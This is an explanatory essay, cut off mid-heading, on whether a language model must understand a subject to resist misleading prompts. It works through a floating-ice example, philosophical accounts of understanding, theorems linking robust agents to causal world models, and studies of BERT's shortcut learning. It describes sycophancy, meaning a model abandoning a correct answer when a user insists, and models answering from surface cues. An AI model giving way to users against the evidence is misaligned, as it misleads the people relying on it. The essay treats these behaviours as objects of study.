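# Whether a language model must understand a subject to resist manipulative prompts about it

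## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and generates text in reply. The reply depends on a question's wording as well as its meaning, so a model may answer the same question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. On one view, a model can resist misleading wording about a subject only if it has a meaningful understanding of that subject. If that is right, is such understanding anything more than being good at reasoning in general?

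A question from school physics can serve as a test case. An ice cube floats in a glass filled to the brim with water. Does the glass overflow when the ice melts? It does not, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, which fills the space the ice took up below the surface. Here are five ways to ask the same question.

| What changes | What the model receives | Right answer |
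|---|---|---|
| The wording | Someone pours water right up to the rim, with a lump of ice bobbing in it. Once the ice has gone, has any water run over the side? | No |
| An irrelevant fact comes in | The original question, plus the remark that the glass cost four dollars | No |
| One detail | The original question, with salt water in place of water | Yes, slightly |
| A false premise comes in | Why does a full glass of water overflow when the ice cube floating in it melts? | It doesn't |
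| The user insists | The original question, and then, after a correct answer, a message that the glass certainly does overflow and that the model should correct itself | Still no |

The salt-water case takes a line of algebra. A cube of mass m floating in a liquid of density ρ displaces a volume m/ρ. It melts into a volume m/ρ_w, where ρ_w is the density of fresh water, so the total volume in the glass rises by m/ρ_w − m/ρ. In fresh water this difference is zero. In sea water, at about 1.025 grams per cubic centimetre, a melting 30-gram cube makes a full glass overflow by roughly 0.7 cubic centimetres.

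Any of the five can be a manipulative prompt, meaning an input whose wording pushes a model towards an answer the facts do not support. The push need not be intentional, since a prankster and a user who sincerely believes that the glass overflows may type the same sentence. Even the salt-water version qualifies, because its similarity to the textbook question pushes the model towards the textbook answer.

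Handling rewording and padding requires invariance, which means keeping the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The salt example requires sensitivity, which means changing the answer when the meaning changes, even if the wording hardly does. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives examples of both. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" share no words but mean the same thing. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice.

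Either property is easy to get without the other. A program that prints "no" to every prompt is perfectly invariant but useless. Robustness requires both, because it means answering correctly across a stated set of changes to the prompt. A claim of robustness has to state the set because a model may be robust to rewording but go wrong when a detail changes. The false premise and the insistent user fit this scheme less neatly, since both change what the text means but not the facts about the glass. A model shows sycophancy when it adopts the user's stated view against the evidence or its own earlier answer.

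### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the case for needing understanding runs like this:

1. The possible wordings of a question are too many for a model to memorise along with their answers.
2. Surface cues, which are features of wording or format that went with certain answers in training but do not determine the answer, lead to wrong answers on some of those wordings.
3. Only something that tracks the subject itself stays right on all of them.

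A language model that stays right on all of them therefore has a domain model. A domain model is internal structure that tracks how things in the subject depend on one another, and that the language model can use to answer altered questions. For the ice cube, this structure would link weight, density and volume.

The first premise is hard to dispute. If the question about the glass has ten places where a writer can choose among three equivalent words or phrases, it has 59,049 versions. Adding any combination of twenty irrelevant remarks brings the count above 60 billion. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in a giant memorised table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses it to describe the sceptical view that a language model is a real-world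 approximation of such a table. The arithmetic suggests that a model can't be a literal table, though it could still rely on a large stock of rough rules.

A rough rule can handle many of these changes. The rule "melting ice and a full glass mean no overflow" gives the right answer to the rewording and the padding, and a program that always followed it would also resist the false premise and the insistent user. It fails only in the version with salt. The third premise therefore needs the word "all", because over a narrow enough set of changes, a surface cue works as well as knowing the physics. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the third premise for decision tasks, and its theorem also needs a large set of changes.

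### Why training can reward surface cues

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it passages from an enormous body of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that came next, computes a penalty for the error (the loss), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this many times. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. They also train reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer, on mathematics and coding problems where a program can check the result.

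The training loss is the same whether a model predicts a correct token by applying physics or by repeating a familiar pattern. If 99 in 100 training passages about ice in a full glass concern fresh water, a rule that works only for fresh water adds almost nothing to the loss, and the training pressure to replace it comes only from the remaining 1%. Training on checked answers has the same limitation if only the final answer is checked.

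*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a result by Niven and Kao on BERT, an early Google language model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao added examples that negated one piece of each original item, so the words that had hinted at the right answer appeared equally often with both answers. BERT's score fell to chance, because the model had been relying on which words went with which answer.

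But the same training can also produce something deeper. Beckmann and Queloz stress that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. They point to "grokking", in which a network that has long only memorised its examples abruptly starts to handle new ones, typically while its internal complexity falls. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It never saw a zinc ion in training, yet it often arranges a protein's side chains correctly around where the ion belongs.

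Researchers disagree about how much current models rely on surface cues. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, in which reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface shortcuts. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses a different set of critical results, from Apple, as the product of a training quirk in obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. However, Bubeck's reply does not address the Santa Fe finding, because those models got the answers right, and higher accuracy on the same puzzles would not show how the models reached their answers.

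### Three claims that people run together

From here on, "understanding" means having a domain model and using it to produce the answer. Someone who says a language model "has to understand" a subject to resist manipulation may mean any of three things.

The claim may mean that understanding is necessary, so that no model can resist manipulative prompts about a subject without understanding that subject. A single model that resisted such prompts across a wide set of changes but had no domain model would refute this.

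They may mean that understanding is sufficient, so that a model that understands the subject will resist. If "understanding" includes using the domain model on the very prompt in question, this is true almost by definition, because a model that gives way to an insistent user didn't understand on that occasion. The claim worth testing is that a model that uses its domain model on the plain question will keep using it under pressure. That could easily be false. People give in to confident companions about things they know well, and models have reportedly defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it, a pattern known as Potemkin understanding.

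Or they may mean that the requirement is only general reasoning ability, the common factor behind a model's scores on many unrelated reasoning tests. Philosophers who write about understanding mostly resist this view. Beckmann and Queloz, who draw on that literature, treat understanding as an achievement distinct from both accumulating facts and abstract, domain-general reasoning. The ice cube example shows why one might agree. A superb reasoner who has never learned that salt water is denser than fresh will reason flawlessly about the salt version and still get it wrong. But a superb reasoner probably learns domain models faster than a poor one, and may be able to build them on the spot, so reasoning ability and understanding could be correlated even if they are distinct.

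If the third claim is true, developers who want robust models can keep building better reasoners and expect resistance to manipulation to follow. If it's false, they need to check resistance subject by subject, even in models with strong reasoning ability. Quanta Magazine notes that one such model, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

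### What might count as understanding

So far this report has used one sense of "understand", but there are serious alternatives. The oldest ties meaning to reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. Bender and Koller apply a version of this to language models, defining meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. To understand e is to get from it to i. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a system given only the expressions cannot learn the relation.

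Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict how one of them replies to the other, then cuts the line and takes that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the remaining islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for advice, it can only send back something vague and encouraging, because it has never connected the word "coconut" to a coconut. When a bear attacks and the islander begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when they put a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model.

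This amounts to another necessity claim. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". A current model would easily handle the bear example, so a defender of the reference account would have to ask for a more sensitive test or say that current models no longer learn from form alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "LLM" for systems that also process images and issue commands to tools. The account is hard to reconcile with a model that learned only from text and has a long record of correct answers. If such a model got every version of the ice question right, on this account it would have resisted without understanding.

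Reference also has older problems. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both mean something, although neither has an object to point at. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can learn something from being told that they are the same. Because of such cases, *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) treats reference alone as insufficient and turns to the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between what a term refers to and its sense.

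Piantadosi and Hill go further and locate meaning in the role a concept plays among other concepts. Their best example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all of these cases, so a list of objects can't fix its meaning. They all count as stamps because, roughly, someone pays for the thing and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Concepts in physics work similarly. The equation f = m·a doesn't define force, mass or acceleration, but anyone who can use it grasps how the three are related, whether or not they can say what mass ultimately is.

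On this view, a model that learned from text could understand a good deal, because the human concepts that shaped the text left traces in it of how they relate to one another. The octopus has some parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as how one looks, so understanding comes in degrees. Piantadosi and Hill concede that models are more likely to make errors when reasoning about hypothetical or counterfactual cases, and the salt-water question is one of these.

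A third group of philosophers treats those cases as central. For Woodward (1997), a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) works through one of his examples, the electric field around a long straight wire. The field's strength is E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. The formula follows from Coulomb's law, which a physicist can also use to work out the field for a wire bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because changing it would not change the field. Similarly, a man's birth-control pills do not explain why he doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

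This maps almost directly onto prompts. The four-dollar price is the colour of the wire, and the salt is the charge.

Woodward calls a generalisation "invariant" if it continues to hold under interventions, which are outside changes that set or alter one variable and leave the other causal relations as they were. Hooke's law for springs holds until someone stretches the spring too far, while the inverse-square law of gravitation holds over a far wider range. The rules for ice differ in the same way. The rule "melting ice never raises the level" fails if the water contains any salt, but the expression m/ρ_w − m/ρ holds for any liquid the ice floats in.

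Alison Hills (2016) similarly holds that understanding requires "cognitive control", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains. Someone may accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the reason connects to the conclusion. To understand, they must be able to manipulate that connection and draw new inferences from it. Car mechanics have this ability when they make sense of an engine they've never seen. Emily Sullivan, however, argues that plain knowledge already involves abilities of this kind. For example, a person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. If Sullivan is right, the line between understanding a subject and merely knowing facts about it is less sharp than the necessity claim seems to assume.

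### The risk of a claim that is true by definition

The what-if account suits the ice question so well that it risks making the whole claim trivial. If understanding floating ice is just the ability to answer altered questions about it correctly, then any model that answers them correctly understands floating ice by definition. No experiment could then count against the claim that a model needs understanding to answer them correctly.

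The danger is real because researchers have mostly measured understanding by behaviour. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that research on "natural language understanding" has largely tested whether systems perform tasks that people believe require understanding. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the problem in 1976, when he complained that colleagues begged the question by naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". His advice, which Quanta Magazine quotes, was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether they could persuade anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

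One way out is to keep judging understanding by behaviour but test it separately from resistance to manipulation. Researchers could credit a model with understanding if it handles altered details in plainly worded questions, then test whether the same model withstands false premises and insistent users. A link between the two scores would be a genuine finding. But Blockhead, or a more realistic system with many rough rules, might pass the plain questions without any domain model.

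The other way is to look inside the model. Piantadosi and Hill hold that we cannot determine a system's meanings from its training data, architecture or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a mapping between a model's internal states and some state of affairs does not show that the model represents that state of affairs, since models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

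Beckmann and Queloz assemble stricter criteria for when a state inside a model represents something. The criteria they favour require that the state have a causal role in what the model writes, and that the model use the state in a way that explains why it succeeds at the task. They illustrate these criteria with a pattern of activity that researchers at Anthropic found inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many phrasings and languages, and for pictures of it, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. These observations showed only a correlation, so they did not establish a causal role. The researchers then forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which established that the pattern had a causal role in what the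 model wrote.

A comparable test for the ice question would not be easy to carry out. Researchers would look for an internal state that varies with the density of the liquid, whatever words the prompt uses for it. They would set that state to its salt-water value while the prompt still described fresh water, and see whether the answer changed from "no" to "yes, slightly". If a model resisted all five prompts but showed no such dependence anywhere, that would count against the necessity claim. Evidence against sufficiency would be a model that clearly showed the dependence on the plain question but still answered that the glass overflows when a user insisted it did.

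## The mathematical argument that robustness requires a domain model

Intuition alone can't settle whether a system must track a subject to answer every version of a question about it correctly. Attempts to prove something similar go back at least to 1970, when the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the proof establishes much less than the usual interpretation of the theorem, which is that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. The proof shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible follows a fixed rule for which action to take in each situation. That rule counts as the model, even though it may assign the same action to every situation, so a program that prints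 "no" to every prompt would count as having a model of the subject of the prompts.

In 2024, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes to that environment. An agent here is anything that takes in information and picks a decision, such as a doctor making a diagnosis or a language model answering a question.

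### One rash and two causal models

The kind of causal model in the theorem is a causal Bayesian network, which has two parts. One is a graph whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never loop back. The other is a set of probabilities, one for each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes. Multiplying them gives the probability of any complete situation:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | causes of vₙ)

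Suppose an illness, Y, affects 20% of patients, and a rash, X, appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If the illness causes the rash, the graph is Y → X. Of all patients, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% are ill and have a rash, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% are healthy and have one. The probability of illness given a rash is therefore 18/26, or about 0.69.

The same percentages also fit a world in which the rash causes the illness. In that world, 26% of people get the rash for some reason, 69% of them fall ill because of it, and 3% of everyone else falls ill. A hospital could not tell the two worlds apart from patient records, however many it collected.

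An intervention can distinguish whether illness causes the rash or the rash causes illness. Suppose the hospital gives every patient, ill or healthy, a drug that always causes this rash. This intervention is written do(X = 1), and we calculate its effect by dropping the factor for X, the variable the hospital has set, and keeping the other factors. If illness causes the rash, P(X | Y) drops out and the probability of illness returns to 0.2, because a rash that every patient has doesn't help identify who is ill. If the rash causes illness, P(X) drops out but P(Y | X) remains, so the probability stays at 0.69.

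| What the agent knows | If illness causes rash | If rash causes illness |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a rash | 0.69, best guess "ill" | 0.69, best guess "ill" |
| A drug gave the patient the rash | 0.20, best guess "not ill" | 0.69, best guess "ill" |
| A drug has prevented any rash | 0.20, best guess "not ill" | 0.03, best guess "not ill" |

Say the agent gets one point for a right guess and none for a wrong one. Its average score is its expected utility, and its regret is how far that average falls short of the best possible. If illness causes rash, an agent that still guesses "ill" after reading about the drug is right 20% of the time when it could have been right 80%, so its regret is 0.6.

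Someone who knows that the agent guesses correctly both with and without the drug can find out whether illness causes the rash or the rash causes illness by asking the agent for a guess in each case. If the agent switches from "ill" to "not ill" when the drug is introduced, illness causes the rash; otherwise, the rash causes illness.

### How yes-or-no guesses reveal probabilities

Two guesses show the direction of the arrow but not the number 0.2. To find the number, Richens and Everitt mix two interventions and look for the point where the best decision changes.

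Suppose every patient has taken the drug, and somebody has also deliberately infected a share s of them. The agent knows s but not who is infected. If p is the ordinary rate of illness, the chance that a given patient is ill is

s + (1 − s)p

At s = 0 the expression is 0.2, so the best guess is "not ill". At s = 1 it is 1, so the best guess is "ill". The guess flips where the expression equals one half, which for p = 0.2 happens at s = 0.375. An observer who sees the flip at 0.375 can calculate p = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2, even though the agent never stated a probability. Richens and Everitt locate the flip by trying shares at random and counting how often each decision comes back. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the flip is quicker, and ten guesses locate it to within about a thousandth.

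Similar questions recover the network's remaining numbers from the agent's guesses. Suppose somebody infects a share r of the patients and protects all the others, with no drug involved, so that the agent sees only natural rashes. Among patients with a rash, the best guess flips to "ill" where 0.9r = 0.1(1 − r), at r = 0.1. Among patients without one, it flips where 0.1r = 0.9(1 − r), at r = 0.9. An observer who didn't know how often ill and healthy patients get rashes could work out both rates, 90% and 10%, from these two flips, because no other pair of rates produces them.

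Theorem 1 generalises this. An observer who knows the agent's best possible decisions under every mixture of local interventions can recover the graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly, including variables the agent never observes. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a set amount or swapping yes and no. The restriction matters because a more elaborate change, such as making the rash depend on the illness in a new way, would presuppose part of the graph that the observer is trying to discover.

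The theorem requires that the observer know the utility function and that the agent's decision not affect the things that determine its score. For example, guessing "ill" must not make anyone ill. No single policy can be best in every environment, which rules out tasks where always answering "no" would be best. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, so that the best decision stays the same.

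Real agents make mistakes, and Theorem 2 allows for them. If regret stays below some bound δ under every shift, the observer recovers an approximate network whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the rash example, an agent with a permitted regret of 0.05 may guess wrongly whenever the chance of illness lies between 0.475 and 0.525. The point where its guess flips can then fall anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.41, so the observer may recover an illness rate anywhere from 0.16 to 0.24. The recovered graph can also omit weak causal links.

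Theorem 3 is the converse. The true causal network is enough to work out the best decision under any intervention, for any utility that depends on the same variables, and a slightly wrong network gives slightly worse decisions. This only mildly supports the idea that understanding is sufficient for robustness, because an agent might have the causal model needed to compute the right answer and, under pressure from a user, not do the computation.

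Richens and Everitt conclude that "There is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model of the system. Their examples are machine-learning systems that already control fusion plasmas and predict protein structures, though their makers often can't explain how the solutions work. If a controller were robust enough, its makers could extract the explanation from its behaviour.

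The result also limits what training can achieve with patient records alone. The records fit both directions of the arrow, so no training method can guarantee good guesses about the drug without added assumptions or other data. Language models do have other data, because their training text includes medical textbooks that state which illnesses cause a rash. But they still have to use that information when the question comes up.

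### Agents with longer goals, average scores and a partial view

The 2024 theorems don't cover agents whose actions change their surroundings, as most actions of robots and software agents do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to these agents. Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their environment is a set of states, and taking an action in one state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence.

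The method again looks for the point where a decision flips. For example, suppose a robot's gripper lifts a cup on 30% of attempts. Its goal is either to press the left button and then lift the cup at most k times in 100 attempts, or to press the right button and then lift it more than k times. A competent robot presses right when k is small. From k = 30 upwards it should press left, because 30 lifts or fewer is now the likelier outcome. The value of k at which the robot switches buttons therefore reveals the gripper's 30% success rate.

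For an agent whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, on all goals up to depth n, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the model's error is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. An agent that performs equally well on longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Even an agent that performs far worse than the best one must have an accurate model if it maintains its performance on long enough goals.

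The guarantee does not hold at depth 1, where goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every such goal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. A language model's answer to a single question is a one-step task, so the guarantee for agents that carry out long plans does not directly support the claim about prompts. The 2024 theorems do cover single decisions, because they concern agents that face altered environments rather than varied goals. Coping with altered environments also takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, since an agent can plan perfectly with the joint probabilities of two variables at each step without knowing which causes the other.

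In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so the formula above guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from their behaviour were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) considers whether an agent could do without a model by acting partly at random. This is plausible because randomness offers shortcuts for some problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, where the efficient method without randomness rests on deeper mathematics. Cifuentes proves that an agent that acts partly at random still needs a model, although the randomness makes the recovered model less precise.

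Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the assumptions furthest. The agent needs only a low average regret over a set of tests, it may choose at random, and it may see only part of its environment. Every test is a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has probability p, and m is the distance between p and one half, an agent that bets the wrong way with probability w has a relative regret of

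δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent with low regret has to get most clear cases right but can ignore events that are close to coin-flips. For an event with probability 0.8, the fraction is 0.75, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 on that bet can be wrong at most about 7% of the time. For an event with probability 0.51, the fraction is only 0.04, so the same regret permits any behaviour.

Simple bets don't reveal how likely an event is, either. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the event has different probabilities but the best bet is always the same. To reveal the probability, the agent must choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, for many different lotteries. As in the rash example, the point where the agent switches shows roughly how likely the event is, though here the agent can't see everything. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret,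 the typical error is at most 0.05.

The partial view also affects what the agent must remember. Suppose two patients have the same rash, but only one mentioned the drug ten minutes ago. An agent whose memory is in the same state for both will make the same bet on both and be wrong about one. To achieve low regret, its memory must therefore distinguish the two patients, but only if the tests include a bet on which they differ. An agent that only has to predict whether the rash will itch can forget the drug. Nayebi proves necessity relative to the tasks, and no stronger result of this kind seems possible, because behaviour on a set of tests can't force an agent to draw a distinction that none of them depends on.

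The tests also don't generally require an agent to know what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. An agent can know how a drug affects patients in general without knowing whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy without it.

### From changed worlds to changed prompts

A prompt that adds "a drug caused this rash" describes a change in the world, which is what the theorems are about. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that Richens and Everitt give the agent each intervention directly, whereas real agents have to discover changes through their senses. Prompts often fit Richens and Everitt's assumption well, because they tell the language model about the change in a sentence. Richens and Everitt argue that being told about a change only makes the task easier, so an agent facing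 unannounced changes needs at least the same knowledge.

Most manipulative prompts, however, change only the text. Of the five versions of the ice question, only the one with salt water describes a different situation. In the theorems, the agent receives an unambiguous label for each change and has one policy for each label. A language model receives a string of words, and two strings with the same meaning can produce different answers. The theorems therefore don't rule out a model that guesses correctly about every drug and every infection rate when an examiner uses one fixed phrasing, but fails when the examiner rephrases. Such a model's correct guesses could still show that its behaviour contains the causal network.

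The framework can also cover a user who insists that a glass overflows. People usually assert this because it happened, so the assertion is normally an effect of the fact. A joking or mistaken user produces the assertion without the fact, as the drug produces the symptom without the illness. An agent that did well under every shift of this kind would need a causal model of why people assert things, but it would not need to know much about ice, since the facts about the glass are the same every time. The theorem therefore requires a model of users in this case, whereas the necessity claim was about the subject of the question.

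Another difficulty is the number of changes a model would have to be tested on. Theorem 1 assumes good decisions under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables. A yes-or-no variable allows four such interventions (leave it alone, flip it, fix it at yes, fix it at no), so an environment with twenty of these variables has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations before any mixing. No benchmark tests anywhere near that many, and a model can pass a test with few changes by relying on surface cues. For example, when illness causes rash, the rule "a rash means ill, unless the prompt mentions a drug" gives the right guess both with and without the drug. The rule contains no illness rate, and it fails when the examiner adds that somebody has infected half the patients.

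In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that demanding success everywhere is also unrealistic in the multi-step setting. They prove that if an agent chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone, without randomness, then unless it is perfect it will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate once the goals are long enough. They therefore certify the agent's world model piece by piece. If an agent does well on goals that depend on only one transition, such as the step from a login page to an account page, an examiner can estimate the probability of that transition from the agent's behaviour with a small error, even if the agent does badly elsewhere. The certification procedure compares this estimate with the true probability, so it works only where the examiner already knows that probability.

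A result that covers one topic at a time is probably closer to what anyone could establish about a language model. It would link success on altered questions about floating ice to knowledge of density, without showing whether the same model knows anything about rashes. Richens and Everitt also expect agents that are robust to a smaller set of shifts to have learned some of the causal network, though their theorems don't specify how much.

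Even where the theorems apply in full, they concern only behaviour, which is why the Alignment Forum post calls the term "world model" misleading. On the post's account, a system has a world model if one part represents the world and the rest of the system uses that part. Reconstructing a network from an agent's decisions doesn't show that the agent has such a part. The post compares the result with a classic theorem in economics that lets an observer assign a utility function to anyone whose bets are consistent enough, without implying that the person has the function in their head. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Understanding also requires that use, and the evidence for it has to come from examining the system's internals, as in experiments on networks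 trained on Othello games or street routes.

### The lookup table

Ned Block's imaginary machine shows how little a system's behaviour could reveal about its internal structure. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block supposes that a large team of programmers has listed every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine stores this list. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. If the programmers wrote the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would converse as sensibly as she does. Block still concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they drew up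 the list.

A similar table would satisfy Theorem 1 if it listed the best guess about the illness for every possible description of drugs and infection rates, finely enough that the gaps don't matter. An observer could query it, find that its guess flips at 0.375 and work out the illness rate of 0.2, as with any other agent. If the table counts as a domain model, robustness does require one, but the requirement is very weak. If it doesn't, the theorem does not prove the premise that only something that tracks the subject stays right on every version.

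*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply whose subtitle calls Block's argument unsound, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. If that is correct, a good enough examiner could in principle detect this lack by talking to the machine. But talking to the illness table would not expose it, because it is built to give the best guess every time.

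The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it could never exist, and Block himself estimates how large it would have to be. There are roughly 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation uses a hundred, the machine's list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the target is a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. If a defender of the definition adds that an intelligent system must also avoid such an explosion in size, Block replies that this amounts to admitting that internal processing matters.

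Anyone who claims that language models need domain models can accept that, because their claim was always about internal processing. It is also about models that exist, so size matters. If each of ten places in the question about the glass of water has twenty possible phrasings instead of three, the question has 20¹⁰ wordings, about 10 trillion. At 100 bytes per entry, a table of them would fill 1,000 terabytes and cover only that question. A language model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and has to answer questions about many other subjects too.

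A model could still get all 10 trillion wordings right without knowing any physics. With a list that pairs each of the 200 phrases with a standard equivalent, it could turn every wording into the same standard question and answer that with a single stored "no". Block anticipated this kind of shortcut, and suggested that a modest table plus a bag of tricks might converse about as well as most people do. The size argument shows that the model must compress the possible prompts somehow, but for rewordings it can do this with knowledge of English.

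Changing the quantities in a question, unlike rewording it, can change the right answer. Suppose ten ice cubes float in a full glass of sea water, each with one of twenty possible masses, and the question is how much water overflows as they melt. This question also has 10 trillion versions, but the answer depends on the masses, so a list of synonyms can't reduce them to one stored reply. A program small enough to exist that gets them all right has to add up the masses and multiply by something close to 0.024 cubic centimetres per gram. If the salt content varies too, it has to work out that factor from the density of the liquid. It is then computing m/ρ_w − m/ρ, whatever form the computation takes inside, where m is the total mass of the ice, ρ_w is the density of fresh water and ρ is the density of the liquid. An examiner could detect a program that only looked up answers in a table by testing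 it on a few hundred versions drawn at random after training had ended.

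## Errors caused by rewording and irrelevant detail

Exposing a system that relies on a surface cue requires questions on which the cue suggests the wrong answer. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen wrote such questions for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence guarantees that another is true. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not guarantee that "The doctor paid the actor", even though it contains every word of the second sentence. BERT, which Niven and Kao also found to rely on surface cues, scored about 84% on the standard test for this task. It scored far below chance on questions where all the words matched but the conclusion didn't follow.

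The cause is BERT's training data, a collection of roughly 393,000 sentence pairs. In some pairs, the second sentence used only words from the first. Of these, 2,158 supported the rule "if the words match, answer yes" and 261 contradicted it. The rule is right 89% of the time where it applies and, as with the fresh-water rule for ice, the exceptions add almost nothing to the loss.

This is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a surface cue instead of the relation that determines the answer. The cue is cheaper to learn because matching words takes a simple comparison, while working out who paid whom takes grammar. Learning the cue also weakens the pressure to learn anything else. When a model gives probability p to the right answer, the correction it receives in training is proportional to 1 − p. A model that starts with even odds on yes and no gets a correction of 0.5 on every pair.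 Once it has learned the matching rule and gives "yes" a probability of 0.89, the correction is 0.11 where the rule works and 0.89 where it fails. The average is

0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.20

so the pressure to learn who paid whom has fallen by about 60%. With a cue that is right 99% of the time, it falls by 96%.

McCoy and colleagues then added sentence pairs on which word-matching gives the wrong answer to the training data, and BERT learned to get most of them right. The network could evidently learn more than word-matching, but the original data had rarely required it to.

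Two general methods of testing for shortcuts followed in 2020. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed the idea of a checklist from software engineering. For each ability, a tester writes simple cases with known answers, changes that should not affect the answer (such as a different city in a complaint about an airline), and changes that should shift it in a known direction. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to an existing test question that usually change the right answer. They also counted how often a model answered every question in a set correctly, which is much harder to do with a shortcut than answering most of them correctly.

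### An irrelevant clause in school arithmetic

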